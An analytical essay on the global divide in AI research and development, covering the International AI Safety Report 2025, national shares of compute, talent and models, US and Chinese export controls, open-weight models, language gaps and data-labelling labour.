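# The global divide in AI research and development

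## What the International AI Safety Report 2025 says about the divide

The global divide in AI research and development is countries' unequal capacity to do this work. A few countries, above all the United States and China, have most of the computing power, researchers and models that go into advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) counts this divide among the risks of AI because countries that cannot build the technology may come to depend on those that can, and because global inequality may grow.

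Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the report, and 96 experts contributed to it. It grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where governments agreed to support a shared scientific account of advanced AI and its dangers. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated an advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the content. They considered evidence from before 5 December 2024 and published the report in January 2025, before the AI Action Summit in Paris in February. The report recommends no policies, so on the divide it only describes the problem and lists the obstacles to solving it.

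The International AI Safety Report 2025 sorts the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks are harms that accompany the spread of AI through society and go beyond what any single model can do. The report lists six: labour markets, the divide, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. The divide clearly doesn't belong in the other two categories, because a country can lack the means to build a model without anyone misusing one or any model failing. It is also a slightly odd fit for systemic risks, because the report ties these to widespread deployment, while the divide comes from the way companies develop AI.

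### Basic terms

The International AI Safety Report 2025 covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform, or that developers can adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The report excludes "narrow" AI, which does one task or a few similar ones, so a country could have good researchers in medical imaging and still count as behind.

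Compute is the hardware, software and data centres needed to train and run AI. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and others can download it, run it on their own machines and train it further. Otherwise, outsiders can use the model only on the developer's terms, usually over the internet.

The digital divide, an older idea than the AI divide, is unequal access to information and communication technology, particularly the internet, between regions or groups of people. The adoption gap is the difference between countries in how much people use AI. In the report's next edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that over half of working-age people use AI tools in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, compared with under a tenth in many lower-income economies. The divide in research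 and development concerns who can build such tools, and a country where many people use chatbots may still have no laboratory able to train one.

The International AI Safety Report 2025 defines the "AI R&D divide" as a disparity in research and development across regions that stems from, among other things, unequal computing power, talent, money and infrastructure. Because the definition includes these causes, part of the causal claim is true by definition. The report still has to show how much each cause contributes and what follows from the disparity.

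The International AI Safety Report 2025 usually calls the countries that lose out "low- and middle-income countries", which are the World Bank's income groups below high income. The label is a poor fit for China, which is a middle-income country but also one of the two leaders in AI.

### The argument of section 2.3.2

The International AI Safety Report 2025 argues that training a leading model has become so expensive that only organisations with a great deal of compute can do it. Those organisations, and the people with the skills to work in them, are concentrated in a few countries. Researchers elsewhere have to make do with foreign models, cloud services and partners. According to the report, this makes their countries dependent and deepens existing inequalities.

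The claim about cost has the best support. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip, typically sold for $20,000 to $30,000 in November 2024, and developers use thousands or tens of thousands of such chips to train a leading model. Ten thousand of them would cost $200 million to $300 million, though developers can rent or reuse chips, so this is not the price of one model. According to research the report cites, the cost of training the most advanced models grew two- to threefold a year for eight years and could pass $1 billion by 2027. A chart in section 2.3.3 puts the training cost of Google's Gemini Ultra, from 2023, at about $191 million.

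Some evidence in the report suggests the divide could narrow. Several technology companies were designing their own chips, which might leave more of Nvidia's for others. In a January 2025 note, added after the report was written, Bengio said the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown with its R1 model that researchers were reducing the cost of using models that reason at length. Neither development comes close to putting a leading model within reach of a university in a poor country.

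The International AI Safety Report 2025 gives less support for a divide between countries than for one between organisations. It says that unequal access to compute is most apparent between large AI companies and academic laboratories, but that gap exists within the United States as well as between the United States and Kenya. For countries, the report cites estimates that American technology companies are the major buyers of H100 chips and lists investments: Google data centres in Nebraska ($600 million) and Missouri ($1 billion), a Meta data centre in Oregon (over $2 billion), and a $1 billion Microsoft initiative in Kenya. The executive summary states that most low- and middle-income countries have significantly less compute than rich ones. This is surely right, but section 2.3.2 gives no figure for the compute that any country has.

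The International AI Safety Report 2025 does not settle how much of the divide compute explains. The section's summary box calls the rising cost of development "the main reason" for the divide, its body calls unequal access to compute "a main driver", and the executive summary says the divide stems "in significant part" from compute. The section does not weigh compute against talent or electricity, so its ranking of the causes is a plausible judgement.

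The International AI Safety Report 2025 gives more data on talent, though the quality is mixed. The United States has the largest share of elite AI researchers and most of the institutions that do top-tier research, and it is the top destination for AI talent. The vast majority of English-language university courses on AI are in Britain, the United States and Canada, but a count limited to courses in English will naturally favour English-speaking countries. India's concentration of skilled AI workers, however, has risen by 263% since 2016. The report suggests that the divide may reinforce itself, because students and researchers elsewhere need institutions in the leading countries to advance their careers, so they move there, and the countries they leave fall further behind.

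As evidence that models come from few places, the International AI Safety Report 2025 states that developers in the United States made 56% of the notable general-purpose models of 2023. The research organisation Epoch AI selects "notable" models by criteria such as technical advance, citations and historical importance. The figure establishes an American lead, but by itself it shows little about poorer countries because the report does not break down the other 44%.

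According to the International AI Safety Report 2025, researchers in poorer countries who cannot afford to train a large language model tend to use an existing open-weight model. That model most likely comes from a country with strong digital infrastructure and probably handles non-Western languages less well. Foreign models and compute typically come with copyright and privacy restrictions that limit what these researchers can build. They often have to find partners in better-equipped countries to get compute or to publish in the best venues. The report gives a citation for each of these claims but no figures, so a reader cannot tell how common the situation is. It lists reliance on open-weight models as a symptom of the divide, although it also counts their release among the attempts to close it.

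The International AI Safety Report 2025 gives the least evidence for its claims about dependence and inequality, although these are what make the divide a risk. It says the divide "could" expose many countries to dependency and "could" exacerbate inequalities, and its executive summary attributes the expectation that the divide will contribute to global inequality only to "some experts". The report cites no case of a country losing access to a model or to compute, and it gives no estimate of lost income. It also does not specify how a dependent country would suffer, which might be through higher prices, a sudden end to a service, or political pressure. The conclusion may still be right, since a country can be exposed to a danger long before anything happens to it, but it is a forecast that the data on costs and talent do not establish.

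### Countries and companies

Section 2.3.3 covers concentration among companies, which it attributes to the same high costs and to two advantages of size. A large company can spread the cost of a model over more customers, and it can use the data those customers generate to improve the next model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 67% of the world market for cloud computing. The report warns that a few companies could decide how AI develops. It also warns of what it calls a single point of failure. If banks and hospitals everywhere run on the same model, one flaw can disrupt all of them at once, in the United States as much as in Nigeria.

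Concentration among companies and concentration among countries overlap at present, but one could change without the other. Twenty rival companies in California would make for a competitive market without narrowing the divide between countries. Conversely, Microsoft's project puts compute in Kenya but leaves it in the hands of a company that already leads. Whether that narrows the divide depends on whether one counts where the machines are or who decides what runs on them, and the definition in section 2.3.2 doesn't settle this. The International AI Safety Report 2025 predicts that investments of this kind will increase access to compute in general but are unlikely to do much about the divide, though it gives no reason.

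### Admitted gaps in the evidence

The International AI Safety Report 2025 states in its summary box that "attempts at closing the AI R&D divide have not been successful", and a few lines later that evidence on how well such attempts work is lacking. A lack of evidence does not show that the attempts failed. The body of the section supports the weaker claim that the divide persists and nobody has shown that any remedy reduces it.

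Large technology companies have increasingly invested in teaching AI and digital skills across Africa, Latin America and Asia, but the International AI Safety Report 2025 found no evidence that this increases the number of significant AI models, particularly from poorer countries. This is a demanding test, since a training programme could do its students a lot of good without any of them building a leading model, but it is the relevant one if the aim is to close a divide in research and development.

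The International AI Safety Report 2025 is equally uncertain whether new data centres would attract and produce experts or stand idle for lack of them. Each shortage makes it doubtful that fixing the other would help, because machines go unused without experts, who have a reason to leave if they have no machines to work with. Many countries would also have to pay for electricity grids and internet networks first. The report estimates that these alone would cost billions of dollars in a country like Nigeria.

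The International AI Safety Report 2025 also questions whether the divide can be measured properly. Studies often count papers in top journals and conferences, all of which publish in English. Visa rules and travel costs keep many qualified researchers away from the conferences, and fees keep them out of some journals. Such counts miss work in other languages, so they probably make the divide in research look wider than it is. They do not affect estimates of compute or training costs. The report also notes that little data exists on university AI programmes in poorer countries, especially programmes in languages other than English.

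Much of the apparent AI divide may be a result of the broader digital divide, and the International AI Safety Report 2025 acknowledges that the two are hard to separate. If most of the problem is poor electricity supply and slow internet, measures aimed specifically at AI will leave most of it unsolved.

### The interim report and the 2026 edition

The interim report of May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), treated the subject more loosely. Its section 4.3.2 is titled "Global AI divide", without the words "research and development", and covers barriers to benefiting from AI as well as barriers to building it, which mixes the divide with the adoption gap. It also raises a concern that is absent from section 2.3.2 of the 2025 report, that systems used worldwide mainly reflect the values and goals of large Western corporations.

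The interim evidence relies even more on the contrast between companies and universities. Industry produced 32 significant machine learning models in 2022, while academia produced three. About 70% of people with AI doctorates from North American universities went into private industry, up from 21% two decades earlier. These figures show a shift of power, but it happened largely within the leading countries.

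The interim report lists economic dependence on richer countries among the barriers that keep a country from benefiting from AI, while the full report describes dependence as a result of the divide. Both can be true, in which case dependence and the divide would reinforce each other, but neither version describes this cycle. The full report also added formal definitions, the figure on Indian talent and the paragraph on evidence gaps.

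The February 2026 edition has no section on the divide because Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. They say they want to complement broader assessments, such as the one by the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Of the six systemic risks in the 2025 report, only labour markets still has a section, alongside a new one on human autonomy. A footnote gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the 2025 report had also addressed, but it does not mention the divide, and the glossary no longer has an entry for it. Nothing in the new edition suggests that Bengio and colleagues thought the divide had closed or stopped mattering.

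Parts of the old section now appear in other chapters. A chart of notable models by country is used to support the argument about single points of failure. According to the chapter on labour markets, AI could widen inequality between countries, but mainly because rich countries are likely to benefit from it sooner. That is an effect of adoption, and it would arise even if every country could build its own models.

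Bengio and colleagues write that methods such as distillation and distributed compute have made many projects less dependent on large central computing facilities and have helped developers with fewer resources. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. With distributed compute, developers spread the work over many processors or data centres. This weakens the 2025 argument that AI development requires huge compute, but only for developers who follow the leaders. Distillation needs a stronger model, so it cannot by itself put anyone in the lead.

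The later report's other passage calls open-weight models critical if most of the world's people are to take part in AI development, and warns that communities in poorer regions might lose access to them. The International AI Safety Report 2025 had treated reliance on such models as a symptom of the divide.

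## How computing power, researchers and models came to be concentrated

The International AI Safety Report 2025 called compute the main cause of the divide but did not give any country's share of the world's compute. Estimates now exist, mostly from Epoch AI, which pieces them together from customs records, company accounts and press reports. Other organisations rely heavily on Epoch AI's data, so an error in it would affect many of the published figures.

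### Where the compute is

Taiwanese factories package nearly all advanced AI chips, so customs records show roughly where the chips go. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses these records, plus data on Chinese production, to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. The rest of the world, including Europe, Japan, India, Africa and Latin America, has less than a fifth. The American lead is growing. The United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article on the same data.

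China's share of chips is about 18% by number. Its share of compute is lower because Chinese buyers rely on weaker chips, partly as a result of American export controls. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number for Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures rated speed, but real performance also depends on the task.

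Ownership is just as concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The similarity to the 72% above is a coincidence, because American companies also own data centres abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, which Epoch AI counts as belonging to the cloud companies that own it.

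### Why estimates for China run from 5% to 15%

The highest figure comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which assigns China 15% of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers and the United States about 75%. These shares are based on where the machines are located and cover only systems in the database. Coverage of China is so thin that Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch AI's data on Chinese systems as a lower bound. Missing systems in other countries, however, would make China's share look too large.

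The lowest figure, about 5%, is Epoch AI's estimate of what Chinese companies own, and it leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted, and scales up to account for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles. The medians, about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively, agree reasonably well. But the first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI assumes is between 10% and 80%. It chose a central value of about 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion and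 corporate fraud.

Smuggling on this scale would explain most of the gap between the 5% and 10% figures for China's share of the world's compute. The alleged 300,000 equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which puts its legal stock at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts the median estimate of 660,000 at roughly 3% of the world's compute, which implies a world stock of about 22 million. China's share would then be 5% or 6% without smuggled chips, 8% or 9% with the median estimate, and nearly 13% with the highest.

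Some of this traffic appears in customs data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) treats this gap as a possible sign of smuggling. More recently, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. For comparison, the world's AI data centres had a total capacity of about 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

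None of these shares includes the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, so China can use more than any of them suggests.

### Compute in the rest of the world

Most countries are too small to show up in these estimates. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) instead takes a census of the regions where the largest cloud companies offer their services, recording which countries host AI chips that anyone can rent. "Compute North" countries host chips suited to training models, "Compute South" countries host chips more useful for running finished models, and "Compute Desert" countries host none. A Compute South country may therefore have a modern AI data centre but no local cloud suited to developing a model. The census covers only public clouds, so it leaves out private and university machines, and its categories do not measure how much compute a country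 has.

Counts of data centres are easier to find but less useful. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists 5,427 in the United States, 449 in China, 197 in Brazil and 153 in India. None of the 15 places it names is in Africa. Germany, with 529, ranks above China because the count ignores size. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that three of the more than 60 very large AI data centres Epoch AI tracked in July 2026 were in China.

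The world's stock of AI computing power is growing so fast that it is hard for a small country even to keep its place. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Stanford HAI puts it at 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. This figure is probably too low because the data for the fourth quarter look incomplete, with the total rising by only 0.5 million, compared with 3.9 million in the third.

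Suppose a country has 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.06% of the total stock of 17.1 million. If the stock grows 3.3-fold in a year and the country buys nothing, its share falls to about 0.02%. To keep its share, it would have to add 23,000 H100-equivalents. At the late-2024 price of $20,000 to $30,000 for an H100, that would cost $460 million to $690 million, though newer chips should lower the cost. Growth slowed to 2.6-fold in the latest year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, but at that rate the country's share would still fall to about 0.02%.

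A country's chips remain just as useful when its share shrinks. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Each run would use a few tens of thousands of them, so the country in the example could probably train such a model if it took longer, though the model would be several years behind the leaders.

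### What training costs now

The International AI Safety Report 2025 cited a forecast that the most expensive training runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. Outsiders can't check this directly because the leading developers no longer publish details such as model size or training length.

According to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing, including infrastructure, in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This money pays for serving customers and running experiments as well as for training. At OpenAI, roughly half of all compute went to research and development in 2025. If Anthropic divides its spending the same way, it has about $5 billion a quarter for research, and a single training run that used a fifth of that would cost about $1 billion. The forecast of billion-dollar training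 runs therefore looks about right and may have been too cautious.

For a newcomer, the total yearly cost matters more than the cost of one training run. Companies that train leading models also pay for the experiments and failed attempts that precede that run, then do so again for the next model.

### Where the researchers are

The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, and Switzerland and Singapore have the most per head, according to Stanford HAI. Elite training is also concentrated at a few universities. Over the past decade, Tsinghua University in Beijing and Stanford each contributed to 26 notable models, and Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh to 25.

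The number of researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. Arrivals were therefore still at about 55% of their 2017 level a year earlier, and about half of the decline came in a single year. Some of that drop might reflect delays in recording recent moves. The figure also counts only arrivals, and a fall in arrivals does not mean that people already there are leaving. A country can have the largest workforce for years after newcomers stop coming.

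Stanford HAI finds that China leads in the number of AI papers, in citations and in patents granted, and that it produced 41 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. American patents still have more impact. The paper count covers only papers in English, which if anything understates China's output, and it relies on software to identify AI papers. A count of papers measures activity better than quality. Citations come closer to measuring quality, but researchers in a large country have many compatriots to cite them, which can raise their totals.

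Data on open-source software suggest that skill is much more widely spread than compute. The American share of AI projects starred by at least ten users on the code-sharing site GitHub fell from nearly 80% in 2011 to 31.7% in 2025. India had 5.2%, and countries outside the United States, Europe, China and India had 27.6%. China had 11%, which is probably too low because Chinese developers often use other sites. Ten stars is a low threshold, however, and most of these developers could not design a leading model.

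### Who makes the notable models

Epoch AI's list of notable models has 95 entries for 2025. Stanford HAI credits 50 of them to the United States, 30 to China and 5 to South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and Britain have one each. LG's research laboratory contributed to four models, so South Korea's third place is largely due to one company. Private companies made 87 of the 95 on their own and universities made one.

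A model counts for a country if at least one author of its paper works at an institution there, so a model with authors in Beijing and Illinois counts once for China and once for the United States. Adding national totals can therefore overstate the number of models. If five models had authors in both countries, for example, the two countries' totals of 50 and 30 would cover 75 different models, not 80.

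The American figure is 53%. The International AI Safety Report 2025 gave 56% for 2023, but that figure covered only general-purpose models. The difference of three percentage points is also only about three models on a list that Epoch AI picks by hand, so it is not good evidence of a decline.

### Is compute the main cause?

The United States makes fewer than twice as many notable models as China, but would make about seven times as many if output depended on compute alone. China contributes to almost a third of notable models with about a tenth of the compute.

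Measurement explains part of this. Much American compute is not used to build models. Google and Meta use a lot of theirs to choose advertisements and posts, and OpenAI uses about half of its own to serve around a billion users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together used about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, roughly a quarter of the world stock. China's one-tenth share excludes rented compute. The list of notable models gives a small, much-cited model the same weight as a giant one. Stanford HAI finds that American models still take more compute to train than Chinese ones, though it has to rely on estimates for the American models.

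Talent is the most obvious explanation for the rest of the gap, given China's research output. Revenue from AI explains little, because China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. But some Chinese developers have other sources of money. Alibaba, which contributed to 11 of the notable models of 2025, can pay for research out of its retail business.

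Efficient training also helps developers with less compute. DeepSeek's R1 came close to the best American models in reasoning at a fairly limited training cost, according to 吴's Chinese commentary *10张图，看懂中美AI较量*. By March 2026 the gap between the best American and Chinese models was about 2.7% on the AI Index's measure. Small American developers have made similar savings. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but does about as well on several tests, mainly because its makers chose their training data carefully. Companies with far more compute can use the same methods, though, so efficiency may help followers keep up but not get ahead.

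The evidence is consistent with the view that a country needs a large amount of compute to train a leading model at all, but that beyond this threshold talent and money matter more. However, China has a huge research workforce and rich technology companies as well as a tenth of the world's compute, so its success doesn't show how much chips alone would help a country without such a workforce or such companies.

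### How the lead sustains itself

Compute, revenue and talent reinforce one another. A developer with more compute can train better models and serve more customers, whose fees help pay for more chips. OpenAI increased its compute about 17-fold in 2024 and 2025. Universities now produce almost no notable models, so researchers who want to work on the largest models have to join the companies that can afford them. Chip manufacturing is another obstacle for latecomers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main alternative to Nvidia, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

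Money may be the first limit on the growth of AI computing power. Companies' capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, and Josh You (2026) argues in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that keeping up the growth after the next few years would require an economic transformation. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. If growth slows further, the share of the world's computing power held by a country that buys few chips will fall more slowly.

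A lead in compute also gives only a short lead in models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reports that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones, although the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. A developer willing to be a few months behind can start from an open-weight model and avoid most of the development cost.

As fewer researchers migrate to the United States, the link between where computing power is located and where researchers work weakens, but poorer countries may gain little from this. A researcher who no longer moves from Beijing to California probably stays in Beijing, which narrows the gap between the United States and China but doesn't help countries such as Kenya.

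## Effects on countries that do not build leading models

The International AI Safety Report 2025 warned of dependence but cited no case of a country losing access to a model. Such a loss has since occurred, although it lasted only 19 days and Americans lost access too.

### How access can be withdrawn

A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a foreign user within minutes, and a cloud company can end a contract. But chips keep working once delivered, so export controls on them mostly limit what a country can buy next.

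On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against use in hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the order.

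The harm from losing access was probably small. Anthropic had released the models only three days earlier, so few customers could have come to rely on them, and its older models stayed available. There is no evidence that users in Kenya lost more than users in France. But the government favoured Americans when it relaxed the order. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including foreign ones. Access to both models returned on 1 July.

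The order matters more as a precedent. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes it in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that in the same month, under government pressure, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first. A delayed release does less damage than a withdrawal because nobody loses a service they already use.

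Foreign governments cannot easily predict the next restriction. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes an executive order of 2 June that directed security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The administration reportedly completed the accompanying framework for developers in August but kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. But the United States has a commercial reason to limit such restrictions. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that they could shift foreign sales to Chinese competitors.

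### Chips, rented computing and China's draft controls

The US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is aimed at China but also affects several middle-income countries. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

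The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Of these countries, only Singapore is high-income. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* lists Brazil, Malaysia and Thailand among the world's ten largest recipients of foreign investment in data centres. The rule therefore affects some of the countries that have done most to attract compute, but will have little effect on countries that buy almost no advanced chips.

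A Brazilian cloud company now needs a licence to equip a data centre in São Paulo, but qualifying American companies are exempt. If licences are slow or hard to get, foreign companies will own more of the compute in countries like Brazil. This is still a prediction, because the rule is only weeks old and requires a licence rather than imposing a ban.

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Kenyan company could keep using a Chinese chatbot, but a Chinese developer might need permission to install a restricted model in a Nairobi data centre. The draft has not cut off anyone's access, although exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until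 a final list takes effect, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026).

The World Bank argues that governments which depend on another country for trade or defence take this into account when they choose technology, even if nobody threatens them. It compares AI with genetically modified crops, where states close to the European Union tended to ratify the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, early, while states close to the United States ratified it later or not at all. The countries that have joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, likewise tend to rely on the United States for trade and defence. This is only a correlation, and the Bank accepts that some may have joined for the investment. Still, the Bank's argument offers an explanation of how dependence could turn into political influence, which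 was missing from the International AI Safety Report 2025.

### Who can test foreign models

A country that relies on a foreign model also relies on somebody's judgement that the model is safe. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations tested its safeguards. Other governments need the developer's permission and skilled staff to run such tests. Even Germany is only now setting up an institute for this work, and LawAI reports that the institute's scope is unsettled.

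A foreign government that had never tested Fable 5 had little basis for deciding who was right in the June dispute. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same software flaws and that the bypass therefore gave attackers nothing new. The US government evidently thought the risk serious enough to stop access.

Poorer countries often cannot check even the simpler AI tools they already use. In the World Bank's survey of low- and lower-middle-income economies, more than half of the government agencies had no mechanism for evaluating their AI's performance. Testing a leading model for dangerous abilities is much harder.

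Tests of AI models by richer countries help everyone when the danger is the same everywhere, as with a model that helps hackers. They are less useful for finding faults that depend on local conditions. In Nigeria, a medical AI system trained on data from wealthy countries recommended more laboratory tests than conditions there warranted. A British tester could easily miss this, because the same advice might be reasonable in Britain.

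### How far open-weight models help

Open-weight models are the best protection against a sudden withdrawal, because a developer cannot recall a copy that someone has already downloaded. The American order in June would not have affected a hospital running such a model on its own computers. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are only a few months behind the leaders, so they are good substitutes for many purposes. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 in the disputed report, although this was a narrow test.

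Anyone can examine an open-weight model without asking its developer. A university in Lagos, for example, could test how a model answers medical questions in Yoruba and then train it further on local examples, if it had the staff and computing power.

The size of an open-weight model largely determines how much a country using it still depends on foreign suppliers. According to the World Bank, small models can run offline on almost any hardware. A country that uses them needs very little from abroad after the download. Larger models need either a data centre full of chips that the major powers control or a commercial cloud service, which is often foreign. A government that moves from an American chatbot to a large Chinese open-weight model on an American cloud depends on two foreign suppliers instead of one, though it can change either of them more easily.

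The supply of new open-weight models could also shrink. The Bank finds that developers have released a falling share of notable models openly since 2020. The November rule adds to the risk because Chinese developers rent compute abroad. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times (2026), *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. An American measure against China could therefore delay models that other countries depend on. China's draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licences for open-source exports, so Beijing apparently wants the releases to continue. It would still have some control over them.

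If all new releases stopped, existing copies of models would keep working but fall further behind the leading models each month. This would matter a lot for defending against new cyberattacks but hardly at all for sorting letters.

### Language

Developers train language models on text that is mostly in a few languages. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) argues that models built on this data become standards that other countries have to use, whether or not the models suit local needs.

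In *MMLU-ProX*, Xuan and colleagues (2025) gave 36 models the same 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages. Language models translated the questions from English, and experts reviewed the translations. Accuracy was markedly lower in languages with little training text, with gaps of up to 24.3%. Newer models may well have narrowed these gaps. But the questions came from an English-language test, so they barely test whether a model knows Kenyan land law or which crops grow in Senegal.

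The World Bank reports a similar pattern for questions about public services, which AI answers better in English-speaking countries than elsewhere, even after allowing for national income. So the gap is not only due to poor countries publishing less information.

Language also affects the cost of using a model. Developers usually charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. The number of tokens in a sentence depends on the language and on the model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, as Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) explain in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*.

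Suppose an English sentence takes 20 tokens and its translation takes 60. At $5 per million tokens, a health service that processes a million such sentences pays $100 in English and $300 in the other language. If incomes in the second country are a tenth as high, the service costs 30 times as much relative to income. The model also takes about three times as long to write the same answer in that language, because it produces one token at a time, and it can handle only a third as much text at once.

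For many uses this is still cheap. At the same price, a 200-token English message costs a tenth of a cent, and its translation would cost three-tenths. Customers can also look for a model with a better tokenizer. Lower accuracy is probably the more serious problem, since a wrong answer about a medicine can harm a patient.

The divide in research and development causes only part of the language gap. Models do well in German and Spanish, even though no German or Spanish company leads in AI, because those languages have a lot of text and many paying customers. A language with little text and few paying customers may need someone to build or adapt a model for it, which is more likely to happen if researchers who speak the language have the means to do it.

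### Data work

Workers in poorer countries help build leading models, but often in the worst-paid jobs, collecting, labelling and checking the data that models learn from. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a *Time* investigation, examines a project in which workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT.

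OpenAI paid the outsourcing company Sama $12.50 an hour for this work, and the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2, or 11% to 16% of that. Sama had to cover its other costs from the difference. The three contracts for the project, signed in late 2021, were worth about $200,000 in total. One worker described recurring visions after reading a graphic passage. This was a single project with unusually disturbing material, so it should not be treated as typical of all data work.

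The case for such work is that the alternatives may be worse. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour, so the pay was low by American standards but roughly normal for local office work. By its own count, Sama had helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty. A comparison of wages, however, does not account for psychological harm.

Job advertisements suggest that this division of labour is common. The World Bank finds that AI-related vacancies in low- and middle-income countries, excluding China, are more often in fields such as data entry and analysis, and less often in AI development, than those in rich countries. But these fields cover much more than labelling, and advertisements miss people who pick up small tasks on online platforms.

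AI can already do some of the simpler labelling. *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi et al., 2023) compared the model with human workers at classifying tweets and news articles. ChatGPT was more accurate on most tasks and cost about a thirtieth as much. Models are much better now, so the economic case for replacing human labellers must be stronger.

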